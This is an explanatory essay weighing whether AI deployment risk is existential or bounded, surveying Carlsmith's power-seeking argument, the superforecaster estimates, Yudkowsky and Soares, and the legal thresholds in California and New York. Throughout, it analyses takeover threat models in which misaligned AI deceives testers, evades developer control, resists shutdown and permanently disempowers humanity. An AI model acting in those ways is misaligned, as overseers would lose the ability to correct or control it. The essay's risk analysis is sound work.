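# Is the risk from AI deployment existential or bounded? The arguments and the evidence

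## What makes a risk existential rather than bounded

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or damage humanity's prospects beyond recovery. Some researchers believe companies run this risk when they deploy unsafe systems. Others expect the same systems to cause serious harm, including fraud, lost jobs, cyberattacks and possibly a great many deaths, but think the damage would be limited and that people could repair it and correct the cause. Much of the disagreement concerns facts about the technology, but some of it comes from using the same word for different things. Lawmakers, survey researchers and philosophers all write about "catastrophe", but the events they mean differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred million.

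The idea is much older than today's systems. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind. He thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the possible causes of extinction in *Existential Risks* (2002), and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide readership. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several hundred researchers and executives signed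 it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no mechanism or probability, so the signatures show little more than that well-informed people took the danger seriously.

### Deployment, agents and misalignment

Deployment means putting an AI system to real use. The familiar case is public release, when a company opens a model to customers through an app or programming interface. A company also deploys a model when its own staff use it to write code or run experiments, which can start well before any customer sees it.

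The legal meaning of "deployment" is narrower. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a developer "deploys" a model only by making it available to a third party, and access mainly for development or evaluation does not count (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Separate provisions require large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. For the existential question, internal use matters at least as much as release, because a model used inside a laboratory may have access to training runs, unreleased research and the company's own security tools, which few customers' copies have.

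A system's reach depends not only on who uses it but also on what it can do without a person. When a chatbot answers a question about a faulty program, a person still has to make the repair, so harm usually occurs only if someone reads the answer and decides to act on it. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other systems. It can open the program's files, change them, run the tests and perhaps install the new version on a live server, so it can cause damage before anyone checks its work.

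Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates it from misuse, where a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm, and from systemic risk, which comes from the spread of AI through the economy and politics even if no single system misbehaves. In Bostrom's 2002 illustration, which is still the standard kind, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. That machine is also a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Misalignment and superintelligence are independent, since a misaligned system of modest ability might delete a database, while a superintelligence that did what people wanted would not be misaligned,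 though it would raise other questions, such as who gave the instructions.

### What counts as existential

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the harm to them is endurable or terminal. Car theft is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) extended the measure of scope to include all, or almost all, future generations. It defined an existential catastrophe as either early extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development.

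The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *Existential risk*, defines existential risks as those that could destroy humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) divides existential catastrophes into three kinds by what they make permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world whose civilization survives but cannot escape a terrible form.

Unlike extinction, a collapse without recovery leaves survivors, but industry, science and large-scale government never return. Bostrom conceded in 2013 that one might expect civilization to be rebuilt even after a complete global collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain what would prevent recovery. This requirement makes collapse the hardest of Ord's three forms to argue for.

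A permanently bad future could be a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, or a world where AI systems hold decisive power and humans are alive, perhaps even comfortable, but unable to change course. Grey and Segerie count both as existential. Such futures matter more for AI than for most other hazards, since an asteroid impact, for example, would not leave the asteroid in control of the survivors.

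In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of possible definitions, Greaves (2023) argues that limiting the term to extinction omits outcomes that analysts fear just as much. Her examples include a war or pandemic that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence level, and a climate so altered that Earth can permanently support far fewer people. Calling any outcome short of extinction existential involves a forecast that the damage will be permanent. If an existential catastrophe is defined as an event that in fact destroys most of the value of humanity's future, nobody can be sure at the time that one has happened. For example, if a dictatorship used AI to take over the world, observers a year later might reasonably call this existential, but they would be wrong if the regime fell after forty years. Greaves therefore prefers definitions based on expected value, which is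 the average value of possible futures weighted by their probability on the evidence.

The definition of existential risk also contains a value judgement. Bostrom's 2013 classification includes "plateauing", in which technology levels off somewhat above the present level and stays there for as long as humanity lasts. A reader who values technological maturity less than he does might find that disappointing but not catastrophic. Moral philosophers can dispute even how bad extinction would be because, as Greaves points out, that depends partly on whether the absence of future people is a loss at all. Bostrom and Greaves also care more about intelligent life in general than about one biological species, so on their definitions it need not be a catastrophe if flourishing machines replaced humans. In the practical argument about AI, however, the death of every human being counts as existential,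 whatever survives.

Disasters that affect the whole world but leave people able to rebuild fall below this line. Bostrom chose severe examples in 2002: a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade. Grey and Segerie add the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the influenza of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes in 2013, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit saw a much greater difference between the two wars, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. Today the surviving 1% would number about 83 million, roughly the population of Germany.

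### Three tests of a bounded harm

A harm is bounded if the loss has a ceiling, society can recover from it, and society can learn from the failure and try again. A bounded harm can still be large or unacceptable.

A risk is bounded only if something limits the harm. A crash of one self-driving car can kill only people in or near the car. If a software update puts the same fault into every car of a fleet, the possible harm is greater, but it is still limited by the size of the fleet and the traffic around it. An infectious pathogen has no such built-in limit. Its spread ends through immunity, isolation or treatment, so anyone who claims the harm is bounded has to show that at least one of these would work in time. Software that can copy itself from computer to computer raises the same problem. A long record of accidents that stopped early is reassuring only to the extent that people know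 what stopped them and whether it would also stop a more capable system.

Recovery here means the recovery of society as a whole. A disaster that humanity survives still kills people, and Bostrom noted in 2002 that it can be terminal for a city or a persecuted people. For society to recover, enough people must survive with enough knowledge to rebuild, and they must be free to do so. Natural disasters rarely threaten that freedom. The plague did not keep its survivors from rebuilding Europe, for example, but an AI system with aims of its own might resist people trying to switch it off. The impressive historical record of recovery from plagues and wars therefore applies to AI only if humans keep the power to overrule the systems that did the damage.

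Learning needs survivors, a usable record of what went wrong, and a second chance. Societies manage most hazards by learning from them. Bostrom's list of risks that people have handled by trial and error includes car accidents, epidemics, Bhopal and Chernobyl, and he argued that the method is useless against existential risks because no one can apply the lesson afterwards. This test differs from the recovery test because a civilization can recover without learning. In "recurrent collapse", one of Bostrom's scenarios from 2013, civilization rebuilds after every collapse and then collapses again, without end. One can imagine a milder version for AI, in which companies repair the damage from each incident but competition pushes them to deploy similar systems before anyone has understood the fault, so that limited losses keep recurring with no limit on their total.

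A risk is bounded if society can recover from the harm and learn from it, whatever the death toll. A hiring program that wrongly rejects qualified applicants is clearly bounded, since courts can order compensation and the employer can replace the program. The 1918 influenza killed an appalling number of people, but it was bounded because it ended, societies recovered, and medicine learned from it. A permanent world dictatorship that relied on AI surveillance might kill comparatively few people and still be existential, because society could not recover or learn from it.

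The two sides of the debate have different burdens of proof. The risk from AI deployment is bounded only if every route to an irreversible outcome is too improbable to matter, whereas one route with a probability worth taking seriously is enough to make it existential. This difference does not settle the question in favour of the pessimists, because a route that requires many separate things to go wrong may be very improbable.

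### From fifty deaths to everyone

Legal definitions set the lowest thresholds. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A billion-dollar loss from bad investment advice would normally fall outside the definition.

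New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same thresholds and list of incidents. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, adds that a fall in the value of a company's shares is not property damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Older accounts of the act give the original threshold for "critical harm", which was 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

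Researchers set a much higher bar for "catastrophic" than California law does. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss as examples of catastrophic harm. An accident that killed 51 people would be large enough to meet California's statutory definition, but on the survey's five-step scale it would count as "substantial", two steps below "catastrophic". Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for risks that affect about a tenth of the world's population and allow eventual recovery. Mass unemployment could qualify, because they count people as affected even if they are not killed.

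The table sets these thresholds beside extinction, with the world's population taken as 8.3 billion.

| Threshold | Number of people | Share of humanity | Factor by which extinction is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | 0.0000006% | about 170 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | more than 1 million dead | 0.012% | about 8,300 |
| Grey and Segerie | about 830 million affected | 10% | 10 |
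| Parfit's 99% war | about 8.2 billion dead | 99% | 1.01 |
| Extinction | 8.3 billion dead | 100% | 1 |

Extinction would kill about 166 million times as many people as the legal threshold of 50 deaths. That is a gap of a little over eight orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and more than half of it lies between the laws and the survey. But the bottom rows of the table show the limits of measuring by deaths. Parfit's two wars kill almost the same number of people, yet only one leaves anybody to recover. The existential threshold is a point of no return, and a death toll is an imperfect guide to how close a disaster comes to it.

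Equating deaths with dollars adds a further complication. US agencies have commonly valued a prevented death at roughly $10 million or somewhat more. At that rate, 50 deaths come to $500 million, reasonably near the $1 billion in the two state laws. A million deaths come to $10 trillion, a hundred times the $100 billion that the survey places at the same level. Hurricanes Katrina and Harvey each did damage on the order of $100 billion, and few people would consider either comparable to a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors may not be equivalent. They also suggest that an authoritarian regime that nobody can dislodge, another of their catastrophic harms, might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

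Each of these definitions is defensible. A state that wants early notice of dangerous behaviour has good reason to set its threshold low, because regulators should hear about a model that evades its developer's control and injures 60 people. But a figure quoted without its definition can mislead. A developer may report a low "catastrophic risk" in the statutory sense, and an expert in a survey may put the chance of "catastrophic" harm above 10%. These figures cannot contradict each other, because they refer to different events, but a newspaper reader may take both to be about the end of humanity.

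The term "existential" is also ambiguous, though less so. People often use it to mean extinction alone. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, contrasts this usage with Bostrom's broader meaning. The academic review *Extinction of the human species* gives the broad definition but then, for its own purposes, treats "existential" and "extinction" as interchangeable. Two people who agree on how likely every possible future is can therefore give different probabilities of existential catastrophe, because one includes a permanent loss of human control and the other counts only extinction.

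## The existential argument step by step, with a worked probability

Anyone who argues that deploying AI is an existential risk has to explain how a commercial product could lead to humans permanently losing control. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this in six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), and gave each a credence, the probability he personally assigned to it. He considered only one route, in which misaligned AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The argument doesn't cover, for example, a dictator who seizes a country with obedient AI. Carlsmith uses Ord's broad definition of existential catastrophe, so his conclusion could be true even if humans survived.

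### Six premises and their product

Each credence after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

1. Feasibility: by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power (65%).
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek unintended power in use than to build ones that would seek it but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
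4. High-impact failure: some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars (65%).
5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. Catastrophe: that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The feasibility premise defines the kind of system the argument is about. The system must beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. It must also plan using a model of the world that is reasonably accurate about what power over people would make possible. A superintelligence would qualify, but so would a system that was brilliant at hacking and mediocre at most other things. Carlsmith gave this premise a 65% probability before ChatGPT existed, and progress since then makes the figure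 look low.

Carlsmith's main doubt about the incentives premise was whether useful work requires planning and strategic awareness. Companies might get by with collections of narrow tools that don't plan. The AI agents that companies now sell are evidence against that possibility, but they don't rule it out.

The alignment difficulty premise is a comparison, so it can be false even if nobody builds a perfectly aligned system. Developers would only need to make systems safe enough for the conditions those systems will meet, or recognise the unsafe ones and keep them out of use. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many faults unless a system actively deceived its testers, which he thought was possible but fairly specific behaviour. He also expected some developers to deploy systems they had doubts about, because the systems were very profitable or because a rival was about to deploy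 one.

The premise about high-impact failure requires that the tendency actually cause harm, on the scale of $1 trillion. On the figures Carlsmith cites, that is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and somewhat more than the cost of Chernobyl, but only a sixteenth of what Covid-19 cost the United States. He expected smaller failures to come first, so damage on this scale would mean people had seen the warnings and responded badly.

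Disempowerment is a much larger step, but it could happen without a single AI system ruling the world. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees have no say in their future even though no single human institution rules the world. Many competing AI systems could leave humans in a similar position, though he was far from certain that they would. A power-seeking system would have to get past computer security, governments and other AI systems working for people, and a frightening enough disaster might lead to worldwide bans that seem impossible today.

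The catastrophe premise is mostly about values. Someone who expects AI systems to build a good civilization of their own could accept every earlier premise and still deny that the result was a catastrophe. Carlsmith admitted he had not thought very much about this premise.

Multiplying the six credences gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5% by 2070. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new credences for the separate premises, but it takes only a modest change to get there.

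### How far the answer moves

The table changes one or two of Carlsmith's credences at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Change to Carlsmith's credences | Probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Feasibility and incentives both certain | 9.9% |
| Alignment difficulty 80% instead of 40% | 10.3% |
| Alignment difficulty and disempowerment both 80% | 20.6% |
| Disempowerment 5% instead of 40% | 0.6% |

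Because the credences multiply, doubling any of them doubles the answer. Catastrophe is already at 95%, so raising it would barely change the total, and most of the room for a higher estimate lies in the two premises at 40%. A reader in 2026 might reasonably treat feasibility and incentives as settled, which alone would nearly double the estimate, to 9.9%. That figure answers a different question, because it is Carlsmith's implied estimate of the risk once people can build these systems and have strong reasons to.

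Carlsmith ran similar tests with low and high credences throughout and got answers from about 1% to about 40%. He also reported that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Because the inputs are this uncertain, the decimal places above are useful only for following the arithmetic.

### What superforecasters thought of the premises

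Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of superforecasters to review the same argument. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events, mostly over months or a few years. The reviewers first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and last updated their figures in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023) published the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The columns headed "all so far" show each credence multiplied by those above it.

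| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | All so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | All so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that people would have both the means and the motive to build these systems and would find them hard to align. They were much more hopeful about what would follow. Their lower probability of high-impact failure roughly cancels their earlier pessimism, so the two cumulative probabilities are close at the point where AI has done a trillion dollars of damage. The superforecasters' figure then falls below Carlsmith's by a factor of eight at the disempowerment premise,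 and by a further factor of about 2.4 at the catastrophe premise.

The superforecasters also estimated the probability of the whole conclusion directly. Their median was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. Part of the gap may be a statistical artefact, because the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. But people may also arrive at lower answers when they go step by step. On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a higher estimate of 6% for the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can) would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, assuming it arrived by 2070.

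Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the forecasters' view. Their written reviews had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far a record on short-range questions carries over to 2070, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. The first two reasons seem fair. The third seems weaker, because he had warned in his original report that most of the people he talks to about AI were selected for being concerned about it. He had a better reason not to defer on the premise that humanity's permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe. That is largely an ethical question, and skill at forecasting elections or oil prices doesn't obviously help with it.

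### Catastrophe as the default

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, make a conditional argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their central claim is that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Because the claim assumes that superintelligence is built, it leaves out feasibility and incentives, which together reduce Carlsmith's estimate by almost half. The book gives no probability for the claim and defends it as a prediction about where things end up, whatever path they take.

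The argument starts from how developers make modern AI. They use an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and they don't write its aims into it line by line. Engineers understand very little of what the numbers then do. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems grown rather than crafted. They argue that training for success on hard tasks favours systems that pursue outcomes persistently and find ways round obstacles, which for practical purposes amounts to wanting things.

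The next step is that a system would end up wanting something other than what its trainers intended. The analogy is to evolution, which "trained" humans to seek out energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sweetness, after which humans invented sweeteners with no calories. Most of the strange goals that training might produce would be easier to satisfy with more energy and materials and with no people able to interfere, which is the thesis of instrumental convergence. A superintelligence in conflict with humanity would win, even though no one can say how, just as a beginner playing a strong chess program can predict losing without being able to predict the program's moves.

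Yudkowsky and Soares add that there would be no second attempt. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but those systems could not kill everyone, so the real test of their methods comes only when failure would be fatal. Engineers face a similar problem with space probes, which they cannot bring back for repairs. The first serious failure would rule out the recovery and learning that are possible after bounded harms.

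On this account, catastrophe is the default. Humanity survives only if somebody hits a small target on the first try with a poorly understood technique, or if nobody builds the system at all, which is why the book calls for an international halt. The argument still requires that training reliably misses the intended goals, that the resulting goals conflict with human survival, and that people cannot stop the system. A reader can reject the conclusion if they think training usually gets close enough, or that AI will go through a long period of being dangerous but beatable.

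Carlsmith treats these claims as several open questions. Yudkowsky and Soares think the claims are more likely to be true or false together, because they mostly follow from one fact, that developers don't understand or control what they are making.

### Does multiplying steps understate the risk?

Four years before the book, Soares (2021) criticized Carlsmith's method in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that people who want to look reasonably uncertain choose credences near 50% for every step. Six such steps give about 1 in 64, or 1.6%, whatever the subject, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares suspected that it reflected the multi-step format more than the evidence.

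Soares calls this the multi-stage fallacy, citing a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave Trump about an even chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination. One success does not refute a 2% forecast, but the mistake Soares sees is real, because a candidate who survives the first two stages has probably shown some strength that the forecaster missed and that will help at the other four.

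A made-up case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Any single step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. The correct answer is about 27%, because the hard case has a 50% chance of being true and all six steps have a 53% chance of occurring if it is. Conditioning each step on the earlier ones gives 50% for the first, 82% for the second, 89% for the third and about 90% for each of the rest.

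Multiplying the probabilities is valid, because the probability that six things all happen is exactly the first probability times the second given the first, and so on, however many steps the story is divided into. The error, if there is one, is not raising the later credences enough. Carlsmith's credences do not rise steadily, but that is suspicious only if a common cause links the premises. He doubts that there is a strong one, since how hard alignment is has little to do with when capable systems arrive or how competently governments respond. He also replied that some claims do require many things to go a certain way, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He conceded one link, between a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment, and said he was thinking of revising his credence in disempowerment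 because of it.

Carlsmith had tried to guard against the problem with a three-premise version of his argument. His credences of 65%, 35% and 20% multiply to about 5%, as in the six-premise version, but this is weak reassurance because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent between versions. Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he quickly filled in all six premises, he got 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he too was prone to the fallacy.

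Soares also showed that a list of conditions can be chosen to make survival look unlikely. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and the research community handles it competently. Moderate-sounding credences of 50%, 75% and 60% then leave a 22.5% chance of survival. He did not offer these as his own numbers. Carlsmith replied that survival surely doesn't require all three, since a competent community might manage in ten years, or a careless one might get away with an easy problem. The same objection applies to any list of conditions, for doom or for survival, that includes some that aren't necessary.

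The opposite worry is that a long chain of assumptions makes a story more convincing when it should make it less so. In a 1983 study, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge a detailed scenario more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, although it can't be. A detailed account of how an AI system escapes, raises money and builds a weapon can have this effect, because each event seems to follow naturally from the one before.

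Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a related criticism in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support. They use Alfred Nordmann's phrase "radical foreshortening of the conditional" to describe how an "if" about a remote future turns into a "then" that seems to demand action now. They recommend looking more closely at the conditions that such futures presuppose, including who owns the infrastructure and how institutions use AI.

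This criticism applies more to a vivid story than to Carlsmith's arithmetic. Writing down a credence for every "if" helps keep the conditions in view, and he warned that compressing an argument into fewer premises can hide how much it assumes. He also felt some of the same unease about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go". The two objections are compatible, because someone can be too impressed by a story when hearing it and too cautious when assigning probabilities to its parts, and the errors won't necessarily cancel out.

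### Estimating the risk from survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the estimate from the other end. They ask how humanity could survive and identify four main ways:

- a technical plateau, where scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful
- a cultural plateau, where humanity bans the research that would make it so
- alignment, where extremely powerful systems exist but have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity
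- oversight, where some systems do have such a goal but people can reliably detect and disable them

They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Humanity is destroyed only if a threat passes through all four.

This approach is useful because it makes optimists state their case. Stories of destruction may be speculative, but so is a permanent worldwide ban on some kinds of AI research. Cappelen and colleagues raise difficulties for every survival story. Money and talent are pouring into AI, and even systems no cleverer than humans could be dangerous if millions of them ran the economy and the weapons. A ban would have to hold even though each country would gain by breaking it. Alignment has to withstand competition over resources and control. Oversight has to work for thousands of years, the period the paper covers, and small risks accumulate over that time. A 0.1% chance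 of failure each year adds up to a 63% chance over a thousand years.

The probability of destruction is the product of each layer's estimated chance of failing, given that the earlier layers have failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of working, that probability is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance of working, it is about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 1 in 10,000. Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties they describe rule out the 90% case, and that the risk is probably at least 5%. They note that someone who is 80% confident of a plateau must still be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work to keep the total at or below 5%.

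This looks like Soares's advice to build the argument around survival, but the arithmetic has the same form as Carlsmith's. Catastrophe again requires several things to happen, here the failure of all four layers, and giving each failure an even chance still pulls the answer towards a fixed number, in this case 6.25%. A fifth layer that worked half the time would lower that to about 3%.

Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, proposed such a fifth story in a commentary on the paper. Many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, might exist and keep one another from taking over. In his view, a list of survival stories will probably leave some out and so overstates the risk, while an argument like Carlsmith's leaves out some routes to catastrophe and so understates it. He suggests using the two methods together, as an upper and a lower bound. Cappelen and colleagues, replying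 to their critics, accepted that their method gives an upper bound in principle but doubted that the overestimate is large. They compared it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. If you have listed illness, a better invitation and a babysitter who cancels, you have probably covered most of what could keep the friend away.

The comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is, because we have no experience of civilizations dealing with superhuman AI to match our experience of people missing parties. Dung's bounds also hold only if the individual credences are sound. Carlsmith's 5% and the 6.25% above don't form a narrow range containing the truth, because one covers the years to 2070 and the other thousands of years, and they define the outcome differently. The method of bounds does have one solid use, which Dung notes. If a person's lower bound is above their upper bound,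 at least one of the estimates is wrong.

Assuming complete ignorance does not produce a neutral number either. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no reason to favour any layer over another should put the probability of doom higher than it first appears, because of how the layers depend on each other. A simple calculation shows how much the result can depend on what one treats as equally likely. If each of the four layers has an even chance of failing, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. If the five possible endings (rescue by each of the four layers, or no rescue) are equally likely, it is 20%.

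### Where a bounded harm becomes existential

Carlsmith's first four premises describe a harm that could still be bounded. Societies have recovered from worse than a trillion dollars of damage, and a failure that large would give them strong reason to correct the cause. His credences imply a 13.5% chance that all four premises hold by 2070. In about 8 of those 13.5 percentage points, the damage stops short of permanent disempowerment, so by his estimate a huge bounded disaster is more likely than an existential one, by about 3 to 2. On the superforecasters' medians, the ratio is nearly 50 to 1.

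The step from bounded to existential risk therefore depends mostly on the disempowerment premise. The premise contains the word "permanently", and it combines several claims that need separate evidence: that AI systems become able to overcome organised human resistance, that they keep seeking power on that scale, and that people fail to stop them or reverse what they have done. Soares put it at 95%, largely because he thinks few systems will be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone. If he is right, the large warning Carlsmith hopes for probably won't happen.

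The catastrophe premise completes the step, but it adds less to the argument than the disempowerment premise. Permanently losing the ability to steer their future, without choosing to give it up, would already be an existential catastrophe for humans under the usual definition, unless the AI systems happen to create a future worth having. Disempowerment depends on alignment difficulty and high-impact failure, but those two premises support a forecast of bounded harm just as well. Someone who accepts both but rejects disempowerment expects AI to cause one of the most expensive disasters in history and humanity to recover from it.

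## Whether AI will gain decisive abilities, and how fast they will spread

Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about whether AI systems that had already done enormous damage could go on to take power from humanity permanently. To do so, the systems would have to outdo people at things that bring power, such as science, hacking, persuasion or war, before governments, companies and other defenders had adapted. Some sceptics doubt that any machine will have such an advantage over people who have AI tools of their own. Others accept that one might, but expect the change to take decades, leaving time to correct mistakes.

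### From intelligence to power

One argument that a machine could be far more intelligent than people needs no definition of intelligence. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, imagines an AI system that thinks whatever Albert Einstein would have thought, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If the brain works by computation, such a system is possible in principle, because a computer could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson, a computer scientist, doesn't expect anyone to build AI this way. He chose the example because it assumes only talents that a human has already had.

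Aaronson then adds sped-up versions of other geniuses, each able to work with thousands of copies of itself. He thinks these systems would quickly become the leading intellectual force on Earth, leaving people little to do except understand and carry out their ideas. He concedes that the systems would still have limited means of acting on the physical world.

People worried about AI think that a system this clever could get around that limit. Software can already send messages, move money, write programs and hire people, so a system much better than anyone at planning and research might persuade or pay humans to build what it needed, or break into machines that others had built. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker objects to this step in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, arguing that without human cooperation, an AI system that wanted power would remain "an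 impotent brain in a vat". People would have to make its processors, run its power supply and build its robots. That is true of every AI system today, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because companies already do all three for profit and would need a reason to stop.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the decisive jump in ability to come from inside the laboratories. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. In this loop, a laboratory uses its best model to suggest ideas, write code and run experiments, which produces a better model for the next round of research. This is the intelligence explosion Good described in 1965, except that a company's research department takes the place of a single machine. Laboratories face little regulation and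 their staff are unusually good at using AI, so they can put a new model to work almost immediately. The group argues that once laboratories have superintelligence, they can also use it to overcome obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing officials to reduce bureaucracy.

The speed of such a loop depends largely on the work that AI can't do. If AI did half the work of a research project instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, the project would take half as long. The middle column of the table repeats this calculation for larger AI shares of the work. The right-hand column assumes that a quarter of the project's original time was spent waiting for experiments to finish, and that AI can't shorten that wait.

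| Share of the researchers' work that AI does | Speed-up if there is no waiting | Speed-up if a quarter of the time was waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.1 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 3.9 times |
| 100% | no limit | 4 times |

If there is no waiting, years of modest gains don't rule out a later explosion, because automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. If there is waiting, even complete automation makes research only four times as fast. Real laboratories don't fit either column exactly. Their experiments wait mostly for computer time, and a better researcher may learn more from each one, so the delay isn't fixed. But each improvement may also be harder to find than the last, so faster research might not lead to faster progress.

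### Four stages with speed limits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a much slower change. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They call this their median forecast and give no probabilities, so it doesn't strictly contradict a 10% estimate of something much worse.

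"AI as Normal Technology" separates four stages by which AI comes to affect the world. Invention produces new AI methods, such as the language model. Innovation turns methods into products, and adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use one. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which requires organisations, laws and habits to adapt.

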